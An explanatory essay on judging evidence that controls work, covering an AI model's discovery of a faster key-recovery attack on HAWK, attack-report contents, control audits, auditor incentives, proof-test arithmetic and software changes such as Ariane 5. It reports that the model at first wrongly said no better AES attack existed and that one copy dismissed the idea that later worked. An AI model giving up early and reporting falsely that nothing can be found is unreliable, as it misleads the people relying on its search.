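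In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a much faster attack on HAWK. The company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The person supervising the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

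The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal. The attack therefore disproved a claim about how much security a key of a given size provides.

Anthropic could run this attack from start to finish, so it was fairly easy to confirm. An attack that nobody can carry out doesn't refute a claim at once, because people must first check that it is correct. The company also announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven of its usual ten rounds of scrambling. An attacker would need the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far more than any computer could produce. The model found the attack in a week, but two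 researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

If expert review had an 80% chance of finding a weakness like this, HAWK's two years of survival favoured "no such weakness" by 5 to 1, and one miss is not very surprising. There was also a specific reason for doubt. Earlier researchers had proved that an efficient way to find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether anyone could find such a method. This was an unresolved defeater, and an assessor who knew only that HAWK had survived for two years would have missed it.

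The model began with an extensive review of what the experts had published, so it would be unfair to equate its 60 hours of work with their two years. Even so, the effort required matters for every control that has survived so far because attacking it was too much trouble. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026), from the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system, states that AI models can now write working attack code in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

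A control's Common Criteria grade could fall quickly even if nobody changed the control. The three-week attack on the shutdown scored 14 points. If an AI model let a layman do the same work in a day, the points for time and expertise would drop to zero and the total to 4. The shutdown would then fail at every level. Its past survival would still be evidence that earlier attackers found it hard to break, but the operator needs to know how hard it would be for the next attacker.

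Cheap attacks can also help defenders. A budget of $100,000 is small for a national standard, so designers could attack their own scheme with a strong model before anyone relies on it. If the scheme survived, they might have better evidence of its security than HAWK had. How much better depends on how often such a model finds real weaknesses. Anthropic's results can't establish that rate, because the company did not report how many designs its model found nothing in. Researchers could measure it by giving the model ciphers planted with known but unpublished weaknesses.

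### What an attack report has to contain

When the model first tried to attack AES, it claimed that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and it said in one message that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher pressed it several times to look for something new, and three days after the last of these messages it had the central idea for its attack. With HAWK, two copies of the model investigated the idea that eventually worked, and the first rejected it as infeasible. If either search had ended early, the result would have looked reassuring and the weakness would have gone undiscovered.

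Readers of an attack report therefore need to know why the attackers stopped, and enough else to judge whether the attackers could have succeeded. The table contrasts vague and usable entries for an attack on the plant's shutdown.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The shutdown system | Program version 4.2 and the plant network, but not the sensor, valve or staff |
| Effort | Extensive testing | Two testers for 15 days each, including four days on the maintenance port |
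| Access | Realistic conditions | Network access from day 1, source code and an engineer's password from day 10 |
| Stopping rule | Testing complete | 30 person-days, fixed in advance, with two ideas still unexplored |
| Failures | One weakness found | One attempt succeeded and 14 failed, with the reason for each |
| Retests | Weakness fixed | The original attack and three variants failed against version 4.3 |

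The EU's rules for tests on banks already require much of this. The red team must report the flags it failed to reach, the attack paths that failed, any leg-ups and any departures from the plan. The rules do not require it to report the hours spent on each path, which would be useful because a path that two people abandoned after an hour is much weaker evidence that the control works than one they tried for a month without success.

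Rubin (2025) argues that when scientists allow themselves unplanned changes to a test, they raise its error rate, and so lower its severity, by an unknown amount. But attackers can't plan for leads they discover during the attack, and following those leads makes them more likely to find a weakness. Changes weaken an attack when they spare the control, such as leaving the maintenance port alone because the control room complained. If the testers record every change and the reason for it, readers can tell whether it helped the search for weaknesses or spared the control.

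A retest should go beyond the original attack. If the manufacturer removes the maintenance command from a menu but leaves it in the program, the same attack may fail while a slightly different one still works. The Bank of England advises firms to check that their repairs work in operation, and to hire a different company for the next test because new testers use other methods. Under the EU's rules, a bank's repair plan must give the cause of each weakness, the proposed remedy and the staff responsible, but it need not include a retest. A bank could submit a complete plan and wait three years before another red team tested the repaired system.

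## How auditors test whether a control operated

An attacker with an engineer's password could disable the chemical plant's shutdown, so the operator limits who may change the shutdown program. On the first working day of each month, a manager gets a list of the accounts that can change it and compares them with current staff and their jobs. An administrator then removes any account that shouldn't have that access. This review also protects the plant's test results, which apply only to the version of the program that was tested.

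The review happens twelve times a year and can't be run thousands of times in a simulator. Most of the reviews are already months old when an auditor arrives, so the auditor has to work out from people and records whether they took place and whether they did any good.

### Design and operation

A finding of *design effectiveness* means that the review would meet its objective if the manager carried it out as described, and a finding of *operating effectiveness* means that the manager did so and had the necessary authority and competence.

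Auditors of American listed companies make both findings under *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates their firms, sets the standard. An amendment effective December 15, 2026 changes a paragraph about planning the audit and adds a new one, but leaves the rules for testing controls unchanged. A new quality control standard for audit firms, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave final approval in November, takes effect the same day (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). These rules don't apply to chemical plants, but the method works for any control that people operate and record.

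The monthly review could be poorly designed in several ways. The list might leave out a shared maintenance account, or the manager might not know which jobs still require access. An engineer who loses their job on the second of the month could keep their access for four weeks, which may be too long if they left angry.

To look for such flaws, auditors often do a *walkthrough*, following one case through the whole process with the same documents and software that the staff use. For an engineer who left in March, the auditor might trace the process from the resignation letter to the removal of the account, asking each person involved what they do when something looks wrong. The PCAOB says a walkthrough that combines questions, observation and documents is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. It may also be enough to judge operation when the risk is low, but checking one account from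 March doesn't show whether the control worked in July.

### Asking, watching, reading and repeating

PCAOB ranks four methods of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. The table starts with the weakest.

| Method | Applied to the monthly review | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the manager how and when the reviews take place | A review that the manager forgot |
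| Observation | Watch the manager do the September review | Carelessness in months when nobody was watching |
| Inspection | Read the marked lists and removal requests from earlier months | A list that the manager signed without reading |
| Re-performance | Repeat the April comparison from the original records | Errors in the months the auditor did not repeat |

Auditors cannot conclude that a control is effective from inquiry alone. A manager who skipped the July review may still say that every monthly review was done, out of embarrassment or because they misremember. If a manager who did every review would say so with probability 0.99, and one who missed a review would say the same with probability 0.8, that answer is only about 1.2 times as likely when no reviews were missed.

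A manager's statement that a control did not operate is far more informative than a statement that it did. If the manager says the reviews stopped over the summer, the auditor hardly needs to look further. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. It also accepts inquiry alone in one limited situation. If an auditor has tested the reviews properly up to September and there is little risk that anything has changed since, asking the manager might be enough to extend the finding to December.

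An auditor also needs more evidence when the risk is higher, which depends on how likely the control is to be ineffective and how much harm would follow. If a program keeps a vessel from bursting, I'd want the auditor to repeat some of the reviews of who can access it.

American government agencies assess computer security with similar methods, which NIST describes in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2022), known as SP 800-53A. Assessors *examine* documents, equipment and activities, *interview* people, and *test* things by using them under set conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. Examining includes both observation and inspection.

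A test in NIST's sense goes further than repeating the manager's comparison. For example, the assessor could try to log in with an account that the administrator supposedly removed in April. If the login works, the control has failed, even if the paperwork is good.

NIST grades the depth and coverage of each of the three methods as basic, focused or comprehensive, but it doesn't rank the methods against each other. PCAOB's ranking is a useful addition because even a comprehensive interview only collects what people say. NIST is stricter in another respect. An assessor must mark each item "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and must use the second mark if they couldn't get enough information to decide.

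### Where a record came from

On 10 September, the auditor asks for proof of the April review, and the operator produces five records.

| Date on the record | Record | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | List of 14 accounts that can change the program | Access system |
| 2 April | The same list with two accounts marked "remove" | Manager |
| 2 April | Request to remove the two accounts | Manager |
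| 3 April | Log entries for the two removals | Access system |
| 30 April | Signed form stating "April review complete" | Manager |

The log entries are the best evidence here. The access system wrote them automatically when the administrator removed the accounts, so they show that the review had an effect. They would be hard to invent later if administrators can't edit the log.

The signed form is the weakest evidence that the review worked, although it is the only record that names the review. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle*, an alert to American audit firms, summarises PCAOB guidance on reviews by managers. Under that guidance, checking that somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence" by itself that the review works. The auditor needs to see what the manager looked into and concluded.

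An access review is hard to test in a month when the manager finds nothing to remove, because signing off without checking leaves almost the same records as a careful review. The auditor can look for evidence that the manager checked, such as an email asking a supervisor whether someone still needs access, or can repeat the review. The operator could also occasionally add a dummy account to see whether the manager catches it.

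The auditor must also check that the list of 14 accounts is complete. The query that produced it might select only engineers and leave out contractors. If the server has 16 accounts with permission to change the program, the manager could do twelve perfect reviews without seeing two of them. The Center for Audit Quality points out that a control that uses a computer-generated report depends partly on the controls over that report, so the auditor has to test both. Here, the auditor might take a few accounts directly from the server and check that they are on the list.

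Auditors also need to know when a record was made. Suppose the file with the marked list dates from 11 September, the day after the auditor's request. The manager may have copied an older file, or may have done the April review in September. The date typed at the top doesn't show which happened, but a backup from May or an email with the list attached might. A late record isn't necessarily dishonest, since staff might reconstruct the April list from logs and say so. The reconstructed list would be evidence of who had access in April, but not that anyone reviewed that access then.

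Finally, the auditor repeats the comparison using the accounts in the server's April backup and a staff list from the personnel department. The auditor finds that a third account belongs to a contractor who left in February. The manager missed this contractor, even though all five records are genuine.

### Exceptions and missing records

Suppose the operator can't find a record of the July review, though the manager remembers doing it. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, an auditor who can't carry out the planned test or a suitable alternative should ordinarily count the item as a deviation. Testing June instead would bias the result, because reviews that never took place are the most likely to have no records.

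Under PCAOB standards, a control can be effective despite a deviation, because even effective controls provide reasonable rather than absolute assurance. But the auditor should work out what the deviation means for the rest of the testing. If the manager was ill in July and nobody took over, the review will be missed again the next time the manager is ill, so the design needs a deputy. If the log shows that an administrator removed three accounts on 2 July at the manager's request, the review probably took place and someone lost the form.

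The PCAOB bases the severity of a deficiency on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to stop an error, whether or not an error has occurred. A deficiency can therefore be severe even if nobody misused an account in July. Auditors also can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in the financial accounts, because there may have been none to catch.

A second control can reduce the severity of a deficiency if it is precise enough to catch the same problem. For example, an automatic alarm whenever anyone changes the shutdown program would make up for much of a missed review, but a monthly count of logins would be too imprecise to do so.

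The PCAOB requires an auditor to withdraw or decline to give an opinion if the client restricts the work, for example by refusing to hand over records.

### What a clean sample rules out

Auditors rarely check every use of a control. For a monthly control, they commonly check two to five months. If the control is a manager's monthly review, and the manager skipped three of the year's twelve reviews, an auditor who picks three months at random has a 38% chance of missing all the gaps. If the auditor finds no skipped reviews in those three months, they can rule out, at 95% confidence, only that the manager skipped seven or more. With so few reviews, the auditor might as well check all twelve.

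Larger samples are more common for controls that operate every day. Suppose a company makes 5,000 payments a year to suppliers, and a second person must approve each one. The auditor should choose payments from the bank's records, because a folder of completed approvals can't contain a payment that nobody approved. If 25 randomly chosen payments all have a genuine approval, the formula for tests without failure gives the highest failure rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence:

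1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.113

The auditor has therefore ruled out only failure rates above about 11%. This limit falls slowly as the sample grows, and a single exception raises it considerably.

| Payments checked | Exceptions found | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | Above 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | Above 17.6% |
| 60 | 0 | Above 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | Above 1.0% |

A limit of 11% may be good enough for payments. If 11% of payments skip the second approval and one payment in a hundred contains an error that the approver would have caught, about five or six errors get through in a year. The company can probably recover most of the money, and staff who compare the accounts with the bank's records may also notice the errors. Auditors also check the account balances directly. The PCAOB wants an opinion on the company's financial controls as a whole, so the auditor doesn't need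 strong evidence about each one.

The same sample would be far too small for the shutdown. After 25 successful trials, its probability of failure on demand could still be 0.11, and at that rate a vessel that overheats once every ten years would burst about once every 90 years. Supporting a figure of 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the shutdown fails, there may be no other control to prevent a burst, and nobody can recover the loss.

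The monthly review falls somewhere in between. If the manager misses one, a former employee may keep access for another month, which causes harm only if somebody uses that access. An operator could therefore accept an occasional missed review, as long as the safety case doesn't assume that unauthorised changes are impossible.

Auditors can often test automated controls less than manual ones. A program normally does the same thing every time, so the PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the company's general computer controls work. Those include controls over who may change the program, so the case for less testing still depends on reviews by people such as managers. This reasoning is sound for a program that adds up invoices the same way all day, but much weaker for an automatic shutdown that may have to work in an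 emergency unlike any that the testers tried.

The PCAOB also lets auditors skip redundant controls unless redundancy is itself one of the company's objectives, as it usually is in a hazardous plant. An auditor who tested the feed valve's shutdown but skipped the backup as redundant would leave untested the control the plant relies on if the shutdown fails.

### SOC 2 reports and copied evidence

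The operator may also depend on controls at another company, such as a supplier that stores the shutdown program on its servers. The supplier can hire an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 report on the supplier's controls over security and related matters, and show the report to all its customers. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria.

A *Type 1* report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A *Type 2* report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. A supplier that began monthly access reviews in June could get a Type 1 report dated 30 June after only one review. For a Type 2 report on the following year, the auditor would need evidence from several months.

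Even with a Type 2 report, the operator should read the list of tests, because auditors can give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions. The report's conclusions may also depend on customers doing certain things themselves. For instance, the supplier may expect the plant to report when an engineer leaves. If nobody at the plant knows to do this, the engineer's account stays open and each company thinks the other is dealing with it.

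Many accounting firms now use software platforms to collect evidence for SOC 2 reports. The AICPA is worried that some rely on them too heavily, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). One risk is that a firm uses identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients and produces identical reports. Such work does not meet professional standards, but each file may look reasonable on its own. So the AICPA advises peer reviewers, who are accountants checking another firm's work, to look at several engagements if they see warning signs such as an unreasonably short timeline. They should often choose about five, from different partners, and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's.

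A more serious accusation concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software. In *Delve* (2026), an anonymous writer called deepdelver accused it of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Delve disputes this and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported in *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped the company. That doesn't establish whether the accusation is true. The AICPA's alert is better evidence that copied work is a problem in the industry, though it doesn't show how common the problem is.

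An auditor can guard against copied or invented records by collecting some evidence directly from its source. An auditor who takes the access list from the supplier's server would soon notice if a platform had filled in the same list for every client.

### How often auditors lack enough evidence

The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits each year and publishes the results. Its most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the audit firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts, its financial controls or both. This doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the share that falls in Part I.A probably overstates how common the problem is among audits in general.

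The "Big Four" firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. Their earlier rates in the table come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and the latest rate comes from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

| Inspection year | Big Four audits with insufficient evidence |
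|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Other firms did worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found insufficient evidence in 46% of audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. In 2025, the rates at the next two large firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. One of the most common problems at both was that auditors had not adequately tested the data or reports they relied on, the same mistake as accepting the plant's list of 14 accounts without checking it. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

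The Big Four's fall from 20% to 8% has caused an argument. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such a drop about once in 14,000 times. Ernst & Young's rate went from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The post accepts that audits had been getting better, but extending the earlier trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17%. The post suggests that the regulator has become more lenient.

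The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings from the draft inspection reports, though it describes this as speculation because the process is secret. There are some grounds for suspicion. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, and Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The Big Four's reports on the 2024 inspections all had the same date, but the next set was dated from May 21 to July 22, 2026, with EY's last.

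On the other side, EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Early results from the 2025 inspections showed fewer flaws in September 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025), before the new board members began to take office in February 2026. BDO's deficiency rate also fell, from 60% to 34%, and Grant Thornton's fell from 48% to 33%. In October 2026, PCAOB staff reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, 2026).

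I think some of the improvement is real, because it showed up before the new board and at several kinds of firm. The size of the drop is harder to judge, because the blog's trend line starts in 2022, when the rate was at its worst. A rate of 8% looks less extraordinary next to the 12% in 2020. The 1 in 14,000 calculation only rules out chance, and doesn't show whether audits got better, inspectors got gentler, or the audits selected were less risky. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would help. The public can't see the drafts, but audit firms may show the findings to their clients' audit committees.

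Even without the dispute, the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. But they do show that auditors sometimes give a favourable opinion on a control without enough evidence, so anyone relying on such an opinion for a serious hazard should ask what the auditor tested.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

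Safety standards require assessors to be more independent as the danger grows. IEC 61508 sets the minimum level of independence according to the system's safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the system is novel or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the system is novel or complex |
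| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

For the most critical systems, ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, requires the assessor to be independent of the department that developed the product. This independence covers management, resources and the authority to release the product. Under a related PCAOB rule, auditors can rely more on tests by a company's own staff if those staff are competent and objective, but should not use the work of anyone with little objectivity, however competent.

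An independent assessor still has to carry out the assessment, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), from a group of British engineering bodies, advises assessors to plan how much of the argument to cover and how far to follow each chain of evidence, doing more of both when the risk is higher. Assessors shouldn't rely on the safety case's own estimate of that risk, because a case that wrongly rates a danger as tiny would then get only a light check. The client may comment on a draft of the assessor's report but may not veto it or require changes.

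Under both IEC 61508's grades and this guidance, the client can still choose and pay the assessor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested how much that matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. An auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client.

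The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as usual. Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

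Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

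The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that incentives can corrupt an audit, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new audit rules and measured actual pollution separately. It doesn't show that assigning auditors at random would have fixed the problem on its own, since the researchers also changed who paid the auditors and how their work was checked. We also can't assume that false reports are as common in other industries, because an accounting firm or a nuclear assessor may have more to lose from getting caught than a small pollution auditor in Gujarat.

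A second engineer can check a reading of a chimney's smoke by measuring it again and comparing the numbers. A safety case is harder to check this way because two honest assessors may disagree about whether an argument is adequate. Repeat testing would transfer most easily to simple facts, such as whether the manager did the July review. A regulator could pick a few plants at random, send someone to repeat the auditor's tests, and publish how often the two results differed.

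## How long a demonstration remains valid

A SOC 2 report covers a stated period, but people often rely on test reports and safety cases for many years. ONR expects a safety case to state any limits on its validity, including time limits. Evidence can expire because the control deteriorates, somebody changes it, or people start using it in new conditions. At the chemical plant, the valve may rust, a programmer may update the shutdown program, or a chemist may change the catalyst, and the certificates already on file would not show it.

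### Hidden failures and the test interval

The feed valve normally stays open, so it can seize without anyone noticing. Staff find out when the vessel overheats or at the next *proof test*, a periodic test meant to reveal hidden failures in a control that is normally idle. In its guide to computer-based systems, ONR tells inspectors to treat a hidden failure as present until the next test that would reveal it.

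Suppose dangerous hidden failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, and staff test the shutdown every T hours and repair whatever they find. The chance that the shutdown has failed by t hours after a test is:

1 − e^(−λt)

When λt is below about 0.1, this is close to λt. The chance of failure therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. If the vessel is equally likely to overheat at any time, the average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is half the final value:

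average pfd ≈ λT / 2

If a control has 0.000002 dangerous failures an hour and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.009, which is within the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 (0.001 to 0.01). Testing it every two years would double the pfd to about 0.018, which is only SIL 1. Green and Bell (2017) point out in *Proof Testing* that changing the test interval changes the pfd even if no equipment is replaced.

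### Tests that miss some failures

The formula assumes a perfect test. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a perfect test is run under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every hidden failure and causes no new ones, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to reality. According to Green and Bell, technicians may fail to check that a valve closes fully or that the pipes leading to a sensor are clear.

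The share of dangerous hidden failures that a test reveals is its *coverage*, c. The other failures remain until an emergency or a full overhaul. If the operator overhauls the shutdown every L hours, the average pfd is:

average pfd ≈ cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of failures, and the operator overhauls the shutdown only after 15 years (131,400 hours). The first term is about 0.008 and the second about 0.013, for a total of 0.021. This drops the shutdown to SIL 1, even if staff did every test on time and it passed them all. The total is an average over the 15 years, and the yearly figure rises steadily from about 0.009 in the first year to 0.033 in the fifteenth.

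| Testing | Average pfd over the overhaul interval | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds every failure | 0.009 | SIL 2 |
| Yearly test that finds 90%, overhaul after 15 years | 0.021 | SIL 1 |
| Monthly test that finds 90%, overhaul after 15 years | 0.014 | SIL 1 |
| Yearly test that finds 90%, overhaul every two years | 0.0096 | SIL 2 |

Repeating the same test every month isn't enough, because the failures it misses already contribute 0.013. The operator needs a better test or more frequent overhauls.

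A full test of a valve often requires stopping the plant, which is expensive, and restarting it adds some risk. Some operators therefore also do partial tests, moving the valve perhaps 15% of the way to see whether it has stuck. Suppose every failure in the example is in the valve, and a monthly partial test finds 60% of them. With a perfect full test every two years as well, the average pfd is about 0.007, slightly lower than with yearly full tests alone. Rausand and Lundteigen note that operators can use partial tests to improve safety or to save money by doing fewer full tests.

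All of this depends on the coverage figure, which is usually an estimate. Manufacturers may suggest one, but Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, say it may need checking against the actual test conditions. Good records also help to check the failure rate. In an example from Green and Bell, 750 similar devices have 14 dangerous failures in ten years, a rate of about 0.0000002 dangerous failures per device per hour.

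Technicians should record how they found the equipment as well as how they left it. If a technician frees a stuck valve, tests it again and writes "pass", the record omits a dangerous failure. Passing results can also reveal that equipment is deteriorating. A valve that closes in 3.2 seconds one year, 3.5 the next and 3.8 the year after has met its four-second limit each time, but it may miss the limit at the next test.

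### Why the formula doesn't describe software faults

A valve can fail between tests, but a design fault in the shutdown program is present from the day the program is installed. The chance of failure from such a fault doesn't start at zero after each test and grow with time, so the formula λT / 2 doesn't apply to it. Halving the test interval would halve the calculated pfd without changing the program.

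Passing a yearly test does not make the program "as new". If the technician feeds in the same 165°C signal every year, the test will find only broken hardware or an unintended change to the software.

Software doesn't rust, so it is tempting to think that evidence about an unchanged program lasts forever. But the program's inputs can change.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to software that had worked on Ariane 4.

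Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement. Part of their software aligned the instruments before launch. This part had no use after lift-off but ran for about 40 seconds of the flight, because on earlier Arianes this allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown. It converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

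Engineers had foreseen this type of error. They identified seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4, whose flight path kept the value within range. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' specification, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the unprotected variables. The source code didn't mention the justification, which made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to find.

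The project originally planned to use the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual flight path and reproduced the failure.

The project kept the useless alignment function so that the two rockets would have the same software. Lions presumes that people thought it unwise to change something that worked well. This is often a good instinct, since any change can introduce a fault, but here the unchanged software no longer ran under the conditions that had made it safe. Lions recommends finding every implicit assumption in the code about the values it would receive, and including flight path data in specifications and test requirements.

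### When past use counts as evidence

A supplier who calls a control "proven in use" is arguing that it will work in a new setting because it has worked elsewhere. This is good evidence only if the earlier users had the same version, used it in similar conditions, used it enough to support the claim, and noticed and reported its failures. Successful Ariane 4 flights could not have shown that the rocket's software would cope with Ariane 5, however many there were, because none of them produced the same speeds.

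ONR counts data on prior use from reputable sources as suitable evidence for mass-produced "smart" devices, such as sensors with a built-in processor, but expects it alongside other measures, such as commissioning tests. A company may assess a device once for use in many places, but must identify any restrictions on that use. Each plant must then show that the device suits its application, which may require more tests.

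Total operating time can overstate the evidence for a control that acts only in emergencies. Suppose 50 chemical plants have each run the same shutdown program for ten years. The supplier can claim 500 years of successful use, but if a vessel overheats about once in ten years at each plant, the program has faced only about 50 emergencies. If it handled them all, and they resemble those at the new plant, the supplier can claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 0.06 at 95% confidence. If half of those emergencies happened under an older version and are not counted, the limit rises to about 0.11.

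The record may also be incomplete. When the program fails and an operator closes the valve by hand, the plant may not report the failure, because nothing burst. The supplier should therefore find out how each plant detects and reports failures before treating a lack of reports as evidence that the program worked.

### What to test again after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but slow, and might discourage useful repairs. ONR instead expects an *impact analysis*, which works out how a software change could affect the system's safety functions. The operator can trace the change through the safety case, find which claims depend on the altered part, and repeat the tests that support them. (Companies that update AI models face the same problem.)

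| Change at the plant | Evidence in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor of the same model | Calibration and wiring | Calibrate it and try the whole shutdown |
| Same program, new compiler version | All tests of the executable code | Repeat them, unless the machine code is identical |
| Temperature limit lowered from 160°C to 155°C | Tests at the old limit | Check the new setting and test the shutdown around it |
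| Faster-reacting catalyst | The timing argument | Measure the heating rate and recalculate the time available |

A change of catalyst is easy to miss because nobody has changed the shutdown system itself. An operator who retests only when the software's version number changes would not retest the system after a catalyst change.

ONR wants the operator to test modified software on equipment identical to the installed system. It also treats security updates as software modifications, so a plant may need weeks to install a patch for a flaw that attackers can exploit in days. Skipping the safety checks would trade one risk for another. ONR advises designing security features to depend on updates as little as practicable, and having safety and security staff review changes together.

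An impact analysis can be wrong, and even when each one is correct, the modifications can together use up a safety margin. The shutdown originally took six of the ten seconds available. If each software update adds half a second, an engineer may reasonably approve each one, but the eighth uses up the remaining margin. ONR's TAG-001 lists too little attention to the cumulative effect of modifications as one sign of a poor safety case.

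### Periodic safety review

British nuclear operators must also review their safety cases periodically. TAG-001 sets a maximum interval of ten years unless the operator has a robust reason for a longer one. In a *periodic safety review*, the operator compares the plant with current standards and checks whether the safety case is still valid and whether staff follow it. The operator also examines the actual condition of the equipment and assesses at least the next ten years, including ageing and the supply of spare parts.

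This gives engineers a chance to notice gradual changes that never prompted an impact analysis. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, warns that some operating circumstances, such as how often people enter a dangerous area, will change without anyone revising the analysis. It therefore calls for generous allowances when an analyst relies on these circumstances.

A false assumption could remain in place for ten years between reviews, so the operator may need an earlier review if equipment ages quickly, an accident at another plant reveals a problem, or the way the plant operates changes significantly. Operators can also review different topics on a rolling schedule, but ONR still expects an overall review every ten years. If a review finds a major shortfall that compromises safety, the operator should act at once rather than wait until the review is finished.

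If the operator can't justify running the plant until the next review, it must have an adequate case for the time being and a plan for reaching a safe shutdown date.

### Safety performance indicators

Autonomous vehicles meet new roads, weather and behaviour every day, so their makers can't wait ten years to check an assumption. UL 4600, a safety standard for such vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, requires continuing checks through *safety performance indicators*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition extends the standard to trucks. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) shows that engineers still use the standard.

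*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. How smoothly a car takes corners may matter to passengers, but it is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

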